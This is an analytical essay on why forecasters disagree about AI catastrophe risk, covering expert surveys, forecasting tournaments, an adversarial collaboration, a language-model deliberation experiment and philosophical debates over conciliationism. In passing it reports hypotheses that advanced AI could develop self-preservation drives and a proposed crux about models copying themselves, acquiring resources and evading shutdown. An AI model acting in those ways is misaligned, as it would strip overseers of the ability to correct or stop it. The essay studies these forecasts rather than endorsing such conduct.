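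Field's survey of 111 AI experts found that their opinions cluster into two outlooks. In the first, AI is a controllable tool, warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. In the second, advanced AI will be an agent that develops drives toward self-preservation and control. But Field counts two beliefs as linked if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (own arithmetic). These experts are much less consistently divided than Elga's two friends. They also agree on some important matters, with 77% saying that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and only 17% saying that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

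The institute's panelists also had much in common. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed 10% of humanity. Ana and Ben could set that question aside and still judge each other by their records on the pace of AI. I think this puts AI risk between the multiplication problem and the abortion dispute. Ana and Ben have enough common ground that neither can simply dismiss the other, but they have less of it on alignment and catastrophe than on progress.

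### Does the other side lack knowledge?

Ana could still discount Ben's forecast if she had a reason that did not depend on their dispute. People who worry about AI often say that skeptics haven't read the relevant research, and Field's results seem to support them. 63% of his respondents had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. The more familiar respondents were with this idea, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

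Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but his evidence is weak.

- The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated is only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation (own arithmetic).
- People who already find AI alarming have more reason to read about AI safety, so the concern may have come first.
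- Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from one fellowship. They know the terms and worry about the risks, and could produce much of the correlation by themselves.
- Field also had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology. Their opinions barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, one might expect a larger effect.
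- Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

Knowing a field's vocabulary also isn't a neutral sign of good judgment about it. People who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but that is no reason to trust them about it. If Ben had never read about instrumental convergence, Ana could establish that without assuming her own forecast. But to treat it as a serious gap, she would have to assume that the idea is sound and important, which may be part of what they disagree about. Ben has in fact read everything she has, so the complaint doesn't apply to him.

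Skeptics make the opposite complaint, that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works. In the 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers who answered a question about this said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They may have been thinking of the general public. Field also found that the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. So each side knows less than the other about something, but the differences are too small for either to dismiss the other.

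Superforecasters are more open to this complaint, because many have no technical training. A test of their knowledge could confirm that without settling anything about catastrophe. Their record is mixed on whether a lack of training makes them worse at forecasting AI. They did worse than the experts on the tests of the 2022 tournament, but their 2026 forecasts show no sign of a similar disadvantage.

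### Money and selection

Some skeptics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them seem powerful. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, denies this. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt" (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times Australia, 2026). He added that executives sound calmer in public than in private.

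Commercial interest could also lead people to understate the risks, since warnings invite regulation. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. But safety researchers have an interest too, because their jobs depend on people taking the risks seriously. Finding out who pays Ben wouldn't settle Ana's dispute with him, because she couldn't tell from that alone how far the money has affected his judgment, or in which direction. It would help to know whether forecasters change their estimates when they change jobs. Coxon's warnings evidently don't depend on his old salary, but we can infer little about the people who stayed from one person who resigned in alarm.

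Skeptics also point out that people often go into AI safety because they are already worried. Suppose 1,000 researchers study the same evidence, and 50 of them conclude that AI is extremely dangerous and become safety researchers. The safety researchers will all agree about the danger, but their agreement would not amount to 50 independent confirmations, because the other 950 studied the same evidence and did not reach that conclusion.

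Selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, who answered nearly the same question about extinction or disempowerment that AI researchers had answered in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, against 5% for the AI researchers. The wording and answer format differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are not a random sample. Selection can also bias surveys that seem to favor the skeptics. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may avoid a career in building it, and the latest AI Impacts survey probably included too few researchers from the leading companies, because they now publish less in the venues it sampled.

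Selection is easier to establish independently than bias from money. Researchers could ask people what they believed before they entered the field, and follow those who left. But selection mainly affects how much weight to give a group's average opinion. It doesn't show that any particular member reasoned badly, and the 50 researchers in the example might be the ones who studied the evidence most carefully. If Ana works in AI safety, she should not take her colleagues' agreement as strong support for her 20%, but Ben should not take the selection effect as proof that she is wrong.

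Ben's forecast can matter to Ana even if she doesn't consider him an exact peer. If she gave her own forecast 70% of the weight because of her knowledge of AI, and his 30%, hers would still fall from 20% to 14.3% under the linear pool, or to about 8.7% under the geometric pool (own arithmetic). To stay at 20%, she would have to give his forecast no weight, and none of these complaints about the other side is strong enough to justify that.

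## What happens when AI forecasters exchange reasons or copy one another?

In two projects, people who disagreed about AI risk exchanged reasons for weeks or months, but their views barely converged. Forecasters who copy one another agree much sooner, but their agreement is weak evidence, because ten forecasts copied from one person reflect only that person's opinion.

### The persuasion tournament

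The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to make forecasters persuade each other as well as predict. It ran from June to October with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts in teams. They had to write down their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good ones.

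Paying people for accuracy is hard when the outcome is decades away. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other participants will forecast. Each person therefore gave their own forecast and a guess at everyone else's.

The median forecasts for AI were still far apart after the discussion. In the table, "catastrophe" means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

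| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence" during the tournament, with the largest disagreement about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that neither side moved the other much.

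The two groups differ most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' forecast of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times for 2100 (own arithmetic). Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, when asked to assume that AGI exists by 2070, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. The experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure. Even so, when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

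The tournament may have been a poor place to change minds about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and worried about AI more than most. The organizers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions, and McCluskey thought this divided their efforts at persuasion among too many topics. He would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

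Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other people's forecasts, may not show which side was right. Participants who scored better gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among the top fifth of the AI experts, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. Their advantage may therefore reflect familiarity with each other's views rather than better judgment about AI.

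### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, and 11 concerned people, all domain experts. The wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended the concerned group. For eight weeks the participants read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

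They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. If both groups had averaged the two starting medians with equal weight, they would have reached about 12.6% under the linear pool or 1.8% under the geometric pool (own arithmetic).

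The skeptics' opinions may not have caused even the small drop in the concerned group's forecasts. Three of the six members who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They could have learned of that evidence without meeting a skeptic.

The two groups understood each other's arguments and could summarize them well, both during the project and in later surveys. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said he saw no evidence that the participants would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on it. The most anyone spent was about 100 hours, so there is no evidence either way.

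Nor did they disagree about whether AI would become powerful. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. They differed on what would happen around and after that point:

- how long AI would take to become far more capable than people in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
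- whether killing every human would stay difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

Rosenberg and colleagues trace these differences to broader outlooks. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as the arrival of humans was for large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future.

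### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also searched for cruxes, here meaning questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether an independent body such as ARC Evals (now METR) would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

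The skeptics' answers show why the effect is so small. They gave the event a chance of around 1%. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, as they expected, they would lower their estimate only to about 0.09% (own arithmetic). So they could agree with their opponents about what would be alarming and still expect to learn almost nothing from the result. The wording also leaves room for dispute. One reader of the project's summary asked whether evading shutdown would mean renting backup servers from several cloud companies or breaking into secured private computers, which is much harder.

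The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Karger concludes that the groups disagree strongly about when AI will become dangerous, but much less about whether it will.

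That may be right, but the question changed both the period and the outcomes, so we can't tell from the two medians which change brought the groups together. If the skeptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk over the thousand years, the risk by 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe (own arithmetic). They must therefore expect most of the danger after 2100, or have mainly milder disasters in mind, or both. A forecaster who expects AI to make people miserable in 2600 still disagrees greatly with one who expects it to kill everyone by 2060.

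A project with 22 participants can't show how common such disagreements are. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the recruitment itself produced much of the gap, and people with extreme opinions may be harder to persuade than most. The median of a group of 11 is the sixth-highest forecast, which can stay the same while other members change their minds. But the project does show that large disagreements can persist among well-informed people who have worked for weeks and can explain each other's arguments. The participants' medians still differed by a factor of more than 160 (own arithmetic).

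Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reach a similar conclusion from more material. They used language models to extract arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The arguments conflicted mainly over forecasts and over causes and effects, and rarely over current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do now, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. If this is typical, forecasters can share all their facts and still disagree widely. But the guests were speaking in public and may have had reasons they didn't give.

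### Did the participants break a conciliationist rule?

Both groups learned that capable, well-informed people disagreed with them, and both barely changed their forecasts. If the groups were peers, the equal weight view implies that this was unreasonable. Published medians can't establish that it was, because they don't show what each person thought of the others or what each forecast was supposed to include.

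The participants may not have regarded each other as peers. A skeptic who distrusts arguments with many steps will expect people who rely on them to go wrong. The independence principle allows this if her distrust comes from outside the dispute, for example from seeing such arguments fail in other fields. It doesn't allow this if she distrusts the arguments only because they lead to high estimates of AI risk.

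The participants did treat some people's opinions as evidence. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk over time. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new information, and doubt that social pressure was the main reason. A skeptic could therefore be unmoved by 11 worried experts but become alarmed if a few fellow skeptics started to worry.

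Another possibility is that some participants reported their independent impressions, the forecasts they would make from the evidence before weighing what others think. Someone whose independent impression is 20% might lower it to 10% in light of other people's views before making an important decision. She would still report 20% if she believed the researchers wanted her separate judgment. Reciprocal scoring may have encouraged this in the tournament, because the form had a separate place for other people's opinions.

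The participants may also have allowed for the disagreement before they arrived. Anyone who worked on AI risk in 2022 knew that many clever people considered it negligible. A forecaster who had already gone from 40% to 25% for that reason did not have to go down again after meeting 11 of them. This could explain why the groups moved so little, but not why they started so far apart. If Ana had already given people like Ben equal weight, and Ben had done the same for people like Ana, their forecasts would have been close before they met. Karger and colleagues also found that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it, so they can't have fully allowed for the disagreement.

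Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. The lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians, they argue, but less so if they were ordinary people looking for confirmation, with no outcome likely to embarrass them soon. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This is suggestive, but someone who sincerely thought AI would become dangerous only once it was much more capable would forecast the same way.

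A forecaster's reaction is easier to judge when he explains it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and he read the tournament's results as supporting a figure between 0.3% and 5%. He looked for faults in the incentives and the participants, found none serious enough to dismiss the result, and lowered his own estimate to between 20% and 25%. The midpoint between 33% and 5% is 19% (own arithmetic), so he nearly split the difference with the top of the tournament's range, but not with the rest of it.

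Alexander stopped there mainly because he thought the skeptical superforecasters' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, were bad. They had argued, for instance, that recent AI progress was mostly hype. The independence principle forbids Alexander's reasoning, because he used his own view of the disputed arguments to discount the people who made them. Kelly's total evidence view allows it, provided that the arguments really were bad.

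### An experiment with known answers

Nobody can yet check whether the skeptics or the concerned participants would have become more accurate by changing their forecasts. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran a similar exercise with language models on questions that had already resolved. The 202 yes-or-no questions came from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and covered geopolitics, economics, technology and science. They all resolved after the models' training data ended, so the answers were not in that data.

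Three models forecast each question separately. Each then reviewed all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and forecast again. Some groups contained three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5), and others contained three copies of one model. In some groups every model got the same background information, while in others each got a different part of it.

Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores about 0.69.

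| Group | Before reading | After reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, separate information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, separate information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The groups of different models with the same information, which are the closest match to Ana and Ben, improved by about 4% over the median of their first-round forecasts. In effect, the probability they typically gave to the actual outcome rose from 60.6% to 61.8% (own arithmetic). Reading each other's reasons therefore helped slightly more than combining the numbers.

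This is weak support for exchanging reasons. Only one of the four results was statistically significant, and Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for having run four tests. A common adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125 (own arithmetic), and none of the results meets that threshold. The background information didn't make the models more accurate even when they worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much forecasters gain by sharing separate evidence. The questions resolved soon enough to score, and it is uncertain whether a method that helps with such questions also helps with forecasts about the year 2100.

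The copies' scores got slightly worse after they read each other's forecasts, though possibly by chance. Schneider and Schramm suggest that the copies share biases because they share the same training. If one copy makes a mistake, the other two have probably made it too, so their forecasts will seem to confirm it.

### When forecasters copy one another

People's forecasts can also be copies, if they come from the same source. Suppose nine people adopt Ana's 20% because they trust her. Ben now sees ten forecasts of 20% beside his own 1%. If he averages all 11, he will move to about 18.3%. But only Ana and Ben have judged the evidence, and their forecasts average 10.5% (own arithmetic).

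Copying can be sensible for each person and still make the group's average forecast worse. Suppose an expert's forecasts of when a technology will arrive typically miss by six years, while ten amateurs each typically miss by 12. Any one amateur would do better to copy the expert. But if the amateurs' errors are independent, and they have no shared tendency to guess too early or too late, the average of their own forecasts will typically miss by only about 3.8 years (own arithmetic), compared with six if they all copy the expert.

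Several writers think that people who work on AI risk have copied views from one another. Much of their concern is about deference to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject. His 2022 post *Death with Dignity* said that humanity is almost certain to die soon. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that the post influenced people although it contained no substantial arguments, and that a similar post by anyone else would have had far less impact. *The problem of graceful deference* describes a more practical problem. It rates Yudkowsky highly as a strategist, but says that researchers followed him into technical work and put too little effort into convincing the world not to build AGI, which it calls a "distributed correlated failure, caused by deference". A mistake that many people take from one person doesn't cancel out the way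 separate mistakes tend to.

These are the impressions of people who know the community well, and they don't measure how common deference is. In 2022, Sam Clarke asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where many AI safety researchers write, whom they deferred to on AI timelines. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had built an influential model of when transformative AI would arrive. Anyone who saw the survey could answer it, so it is only a rough guide to what researchers do. Still, it shows how deference could make a poll misleading. In 2020 Cotra's median date was 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Everyone who deferred to her would have had reason to choose an earlier date too, and a poll might have recorded a broad shift in opinion when only one person had reconsidered the evidence.

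### Stating two forecasts

Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating both an independent impression, based on their own reading of the evidence, and an all-things-considered forecast, which also weighs what others think. For example, Ana can report an independent impression of 20% and, after giving Ben equal weight in a linear pool, an all-things-considered forecast of 10.5%. People who want to combine many opinions should use the independent impressions, while Ana should use her all-things-considered forecast when she has to decide something.

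Suppose a third forecaster, who also reached 20% on her own, asks Ana and Ben for their forecasts. Ana has already averaged hers with Ben's and reports 10.5%, while Ben still reports his original 1%. The average of all three numbers is 10.5%. If Ana had reported her original 20%, the average would have been about 13.7% (own arithmetic). The first average is lower because Ana's report is already half Ben's forecast, so his opinion counts one and a half times and hers counts only half.

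Alexander considers a similar compromise in his post on the tournament. He could generally act on the experts' view but keep his own estimate intact, so that other people don't "double-update" on his opinions. Sometimes a forecaster needs only one sentence to explain how much deferring would change a forecast. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and added that deferring to other experts would not push these dates back by much. Without that remark, readers might suppose that the commenter had forgotten about the more cautious experts.

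An independent impression is only partly independent. Ana leaves out other people's conclusions but keeps the arguments she learned from them. If she and nine colleagues all learned to think about AI from the same essay, a mistake in it could affect all ten impressions. Forecasters also find it hard to forget a number they have heard, so they do better to write down their impressions before comparing them, as Schneider and Schramm had the models do.

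### Should a forecaster defer?

Gregory Lewis argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that the forecast you make by your own lights and the one you make all things considered should often be very far apart. He thinks that on most questions you should give hardly any weight to the view you find most convincing and should adopt something like an idealized consensus of experts, because your view is one opinion among many and rarely deserves more weight for being yours. This is close to the equal weight view, applied to everyone who has studied the question rather than to one peer. Because Lewis keeps the two forecasts separate, he doesn't ask anyone to stop thinking or to hide their reasons.

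Yudkowsky argues against what he calls modest epistemology in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks you should ask in each case whether the experts have good incentives to find the right answer and act on it. Prices in a busy stock market are hard to beat, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. He argues that central banks are different, because the people who run them don't profit personally from getting policy right. He had sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he believes Japan's economy later proved them right.

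A defender of modesty can reply that people who are wrong about vaccines also have a theory about why the experts can't be trusted. A good explanation of expert failure is useful only if the person offering it can tell real failures from imagined ones, and one success, with the Bank of Japan, is little evidence of that ability. Incentives are still a legitimate reason to trust a group more or less, and someone can often judge them without taking a side on the disputed question.

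Yudkowsky's test gives little support to either side of the dispute about AI risk. People who forecast a catastrophe by 2100 and people who disagree with them will get no feedback for decades, so nothing like a market disciplines either group's views. On near-term questions, where feedback exists, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament's superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did substantially better than educated members of the public. That gives an amateur some reason to defer to them about the next few years.

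*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a LessWrong essay from March 2026, is by someone who tried deferring and gave it up. The author couldn't see how to form a better view than people who were smarter and had spent thousands more hours on the question, but also couldn't find a principled way to choose among those people. Half joking, the author considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result. Deferring to Metaculus, to Yudkowsky or to a typical professor of machine learning leads to very different dates, and choosing one of them requires a judgment about what makes someone an expert.

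A forecaster who had no idea whom to trust could do better by averaging the forecasts than by picking one at random. If Ana and Ben were the only candidates, tossing a coin to choose between them would give an expected Brier score of about 0.020 if there is no catastrophe and 0.810 if there is one. The average of their forecasts would score about 0.011 and 0.801, which is better either way (own arithmetic).

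The author ends up rejecting blind deference because of what copying does to the person and the group. This argument doesn't depend on people who think for themselves being more likely to be right than the experts. Someone who has only copied a date doesn't know how to change it when new evidence arrives, and will find it harder to do useful work on the problem. Surveys and prediction markets also get worse as fewer participants form their own opinions. Lewis could accept all of this, since a person can study the arguments, tell others what she thinks of them, and still act on the consensus.

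The essay's more serious challenge to Lewis is its claim that no way of deferring is neutral. His advice works best where people agree on who the experts are. A newcomer who defers to the tournament's superforecasters will think an AI catastrophe much less likely than one who defers to its AI experts. A newcomer could average the two groups' forecasts, but she would still have to decide whether to include the participants in the 2023 project, the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, or Yudkowsky. To choose well, she has to learn something about the arguments and do part of the thinking herself, even if she intends to defer.

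## In what ways does conciliationism undermine itself?

Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree about how much weight other people's opinions deserve, and so do the philosophers who specialize in the question. Applying conciliationism to that dispute, or to disputes about who is a peer, raises at least four objections. People often treat them as a single objection under names like "self-defeat", but they would prove different things.

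- Unbelievability: while informed people dispute conciliationism, nobody can justifiably believe it. It could still be true.
- Instability: a conciliationist who takes the dispute into account can't settle on any credence in her view, short of giving it up.
- Inconsistency: conciliationism leads to instructions that nobody could follow together, so it is false.
- Peer-undermining: the same inconsistency arises when a peer denies being a peer, even if nobody disputes conciliationism.

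### Can anyone justifiably believe it now?

Dixon states the unbelievability objection in three lines, using the version of conciliationism that deals in belief and suspended judgment:

1. Acknowledged peers who find that they disagree about a claim should suspend belief about it. (This is conciliationism.)
2. Acknowledged peers have found that they disagree about conciliationism.
3. So they should suspend belief about conciliationism.

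The second line is about the actual state of philosophy, and it is hard to deny. The independence principle bars a conciliationist from replying that anyone who rejects such good arguments isn't a peer on this subject. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, jokes that someone who took the equal weight view completely seriously would check the philosophers' graduate school transcripts and citation counts instead.

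Dixon grants that his argument doesn't show that conciliationism is false, or that any argument for it is unsound. A claim can be true even when the available evidence points away from it. If a thief plants an innocent man's fingerprints at the scene, the jury may not be justified in believing he is innocent. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, accepts that conciliationism may likewise be true without our being justified in believing it. If every epistemologist came to accept it, people could justifiably believe it again. In 2009 he had cheerfully suggested that conciliationists keep arguing for their view in the hope of bringing this about.

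Dixon still considers the result serious. On most accounts of assertion, you should not assert what it would be irrational for you to believe. A conciliationist then could not properly assert that her view is true, or even that it is closer to the truth than its rivals. If she asserted it anyway, she would be much like someone who says that it is raining but that he doesn't believe it. She would also have to deny that the restaurant case gives her view enough support, even though some of her opponents find it compelling.

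Someone who rejects conciliationism can ignore this argument, because its first line is conciliationism itself. But a conciliationist who reaches the third line no longer believes the first, so she has lost her reason for giving up conciliationism. It is unclear whether she should then return to it.

### Can a conciliationist settle on a credence?

Christensen explores this puzzle with a story about two philosophers, Connie and Steadman. Connie thinks hard about disagreement and becomes 99% confident of conciliationism, while Steadman has become equally confident of a steadfast view. They discuss their arguments for a day, but neither persuades the other. Christensen stipulates that the arguments support conciliationism and that Steadman has misjudged them. But Connie has strong reason to think that Steadman is as good a philosopher as she is, so she conciliates and lowers her credence in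 conciliationism to about 0.5.

She now thinks it about equally likely that she should have ignored Steadman. If the steadfast view is right, her credence should still be 0.99. A natural response is to mix the two recommendations according to how likely she thinks each view is to be correct:

- new credence = (credence in conciliationism × 0.5) + (credence in the steadfast view × 0.99)

With equal weights, this gives about 0.75. But at 0.75 she is again fairly confident that she should conciliate, so she should give more weight to the recommendation of 0.5. The same formula then gives about 0.62, and further rounds give 0.68, 0.65 and 0.67 (own arithmetic for these further rounds).

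These steps get smaller, and the philosopher Matt Weiner showed in a 2007 blog post that such a series can have a resting point. For simplicity, he has the conciliationist start out certain of her view, with a credence of 1, and her peer start at 0. Conciliationism then recommends 0.5 to her and the steadfast view recommends 1. If c is her credence in conciliationism, it fits the mixing rule when:

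- c = 0.5c + (1 − c)
- 1.5c = 1
- c = 2/3

At two-thirds, the mixture equals the credence she already has. Connie started at 0.99 rather than 1, so she would settle at about 0.664 (own arithmetic).

The same rule has no effect on someone who starts at 0. Conciliationism recommends that he move to 0.5, and the steadfast view recommends that he stay at 0, so his credence must satisfy c = 0.5c, which makes c 0 (own arithmetic). The conciliationist and her opponent therefore end up two-thirds apart, although they have followed the same rule and know the same arguments. The rule gives weight to each person's starting credence, which conciliationists usually refuse to do.

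Weatherson describes a different series, which ends with the conciliationist abandoning her view. Suppose two people accept the equal weight view and two equally able people reject it. Splitting the difference gives a credence of 0.5 in the view. But the opponents stay at 0 because they don't accept that this was the right response to the dispute, and that creates a second dispute about how to respond to the first. If the conciliationist splits the difference again, she goes from 0.5 to 0.25. The opponents don't accept that response either, so a third dispute takes her down to 0.125, and the series stops only at 0.

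In Weatherson's case, the conciliationist's credence falls toward 0 because she forgets her starting point and keeps averaging her latest credence with her opponents' 0, which halves it every time. Nothing raises it again, whereas in Connie's case the steadfast view recommends that she return to 0.99, the credence she reached from the arguments.

*How to disagree about how to disagree* (Elga 2010) explains what is wrong with making these repeated concessions. Suppose you expect rain and a stubborn friend does not. You lower your confidence, but he doesn't change his mind. You should not lower it again, because you already knew that he never changes his mind, so his continued dissent gives you no more evidence than a copied forecast would. Weatherson could reply that each round raises a new question. But anyone who knows that the opponents reject the equal weight view can predict how they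 will answer the later questions, so conceding each time seems to count the same dissent repeatedly.

Even Connie's milder series depends on the mixing rule, and Christensen thinks the rule has strange results when she applies it to conciliationism itself. The more likely she thinks conciliationism is, the more the rule lowers her credence in it, and the more likely she thinks the steadfast view is, the more the rule raises her credence in conciliationism. She would have to treat the steadfast view's decent chance of being right as a reason to be fairly confident that it is wrong. Conciliationism doesn't include the mixing rule, and without the rule her credence drops from 0.99 to 0.5 and can stay there.

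A reasonable credence also probably doesn't always have to survive another round of correction. Weatherson imagines a baseball fan who knows he is slightly overconfident and has a formula for how much. If he gives the home team an 80% chance of winning, the formula gives about 78%. Putting 78% back into the formula gives 76%, and repeating this takes him towards 50%, however much stronger the home team is (own arithmetic). The formula leaves only 0, 50% and 100% unchanged, all unreasonable credences if the home team is much better but could still lose. Weatherson uses this example to argue against one way of stopping his own series. But the example also weakens the instability objection, because it shows that a credence can be reasonable even when a further correction would change it.

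Weatherson has since narrowed his conclusion too, and now thinks his argument is aimed at one defense of the equal weight view, not at the view itself. Kelly objects that the view leaves out the original evidence. The defense is that a peer's opinion already reflects that evidence, so counting both would count the evidence twice. Similarly, if detectives know that a suspect was at the scene of a crime, they gain nothing from a witness who saw him nearby. But Weatherson argues that if a judgment replaces the evidence behind it, then a further judgment based on the first should replace the first, and so on until the thinker has no evidence left. He still rejects the equal weight view because he thinks its other defenses also fail.

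### Does conciliationism give contradictory advice?

The inconsistency objection is more ambitious. If it succeeds, no correct theory of rational belief can include unrestricted conciliationism. Elga, who had defended the equal weight view in 2007, was persuaded by it three years later and declared that conciliatory views "stand refuted". (He kept a version that makes an exception for disagreements about disagreement.)

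Elga uses *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that rates household appliances, to illustrate the problem. Suppose its editors advise readers to buy only toaster X. They also write that their magazine is worthless and that readers should trust its competitor, *Smart Shopper*, whose editors recommend buying only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of the advice in *Consumer Reports*, because trusting *Smart Shopper* means buying only toaster Y, not toaster X.

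He thinks the same is true of an inductive method, meaning a person's basic way of forming opinions from experience. Suppose method M requires anyone who sees lightning and then a rainbow to hold one opinion, while method N requires an incompatible one. Suppose M also requires people to switch to N as soon as they see lightning. Someone who has seen the lightning and then the rainbow would have to hold both opinions, the first because M requires it directly and the second because M requires her to use N. A conciliationist's view on disagreement is part of her inductive method, and it requires her to move toward a rival method when she meets respected opponents.

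Weatherson gives a similar argument with numbers. Apollo and Telemachus, two baseball fans, have heard the same rumors about whether an injured star, David Ortiz, will play tonight. Apollo puts the chance at 70%, which is what the evidence supports, and Telemachus puts it at 30%. Apollo has recently accepted the equal weight view, so he moves to 50%. Then he learns that Telemachus and another friend instead hold the right-reasons view, on which a person who has read the evidence correctly should not move. Apollo considers them his peers in philosophy as well as baseball, so his credence in the equal weight view should fall to 50%.

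To work out what Apollo should now think about Ortiz, Weatherson compares his situation to having two experts, one of whom puts the chance at 50% and the other at 70%. Apollo should choose a figure between theirs unless he is certain which one to trust. Similarly, 50% seems right for Ortiz only if Apollo is certain of the equal weight view, and under that view he can't be certain of it. If he gives both views equal weight, he gets 60%, but the equal weight view requires 50%.

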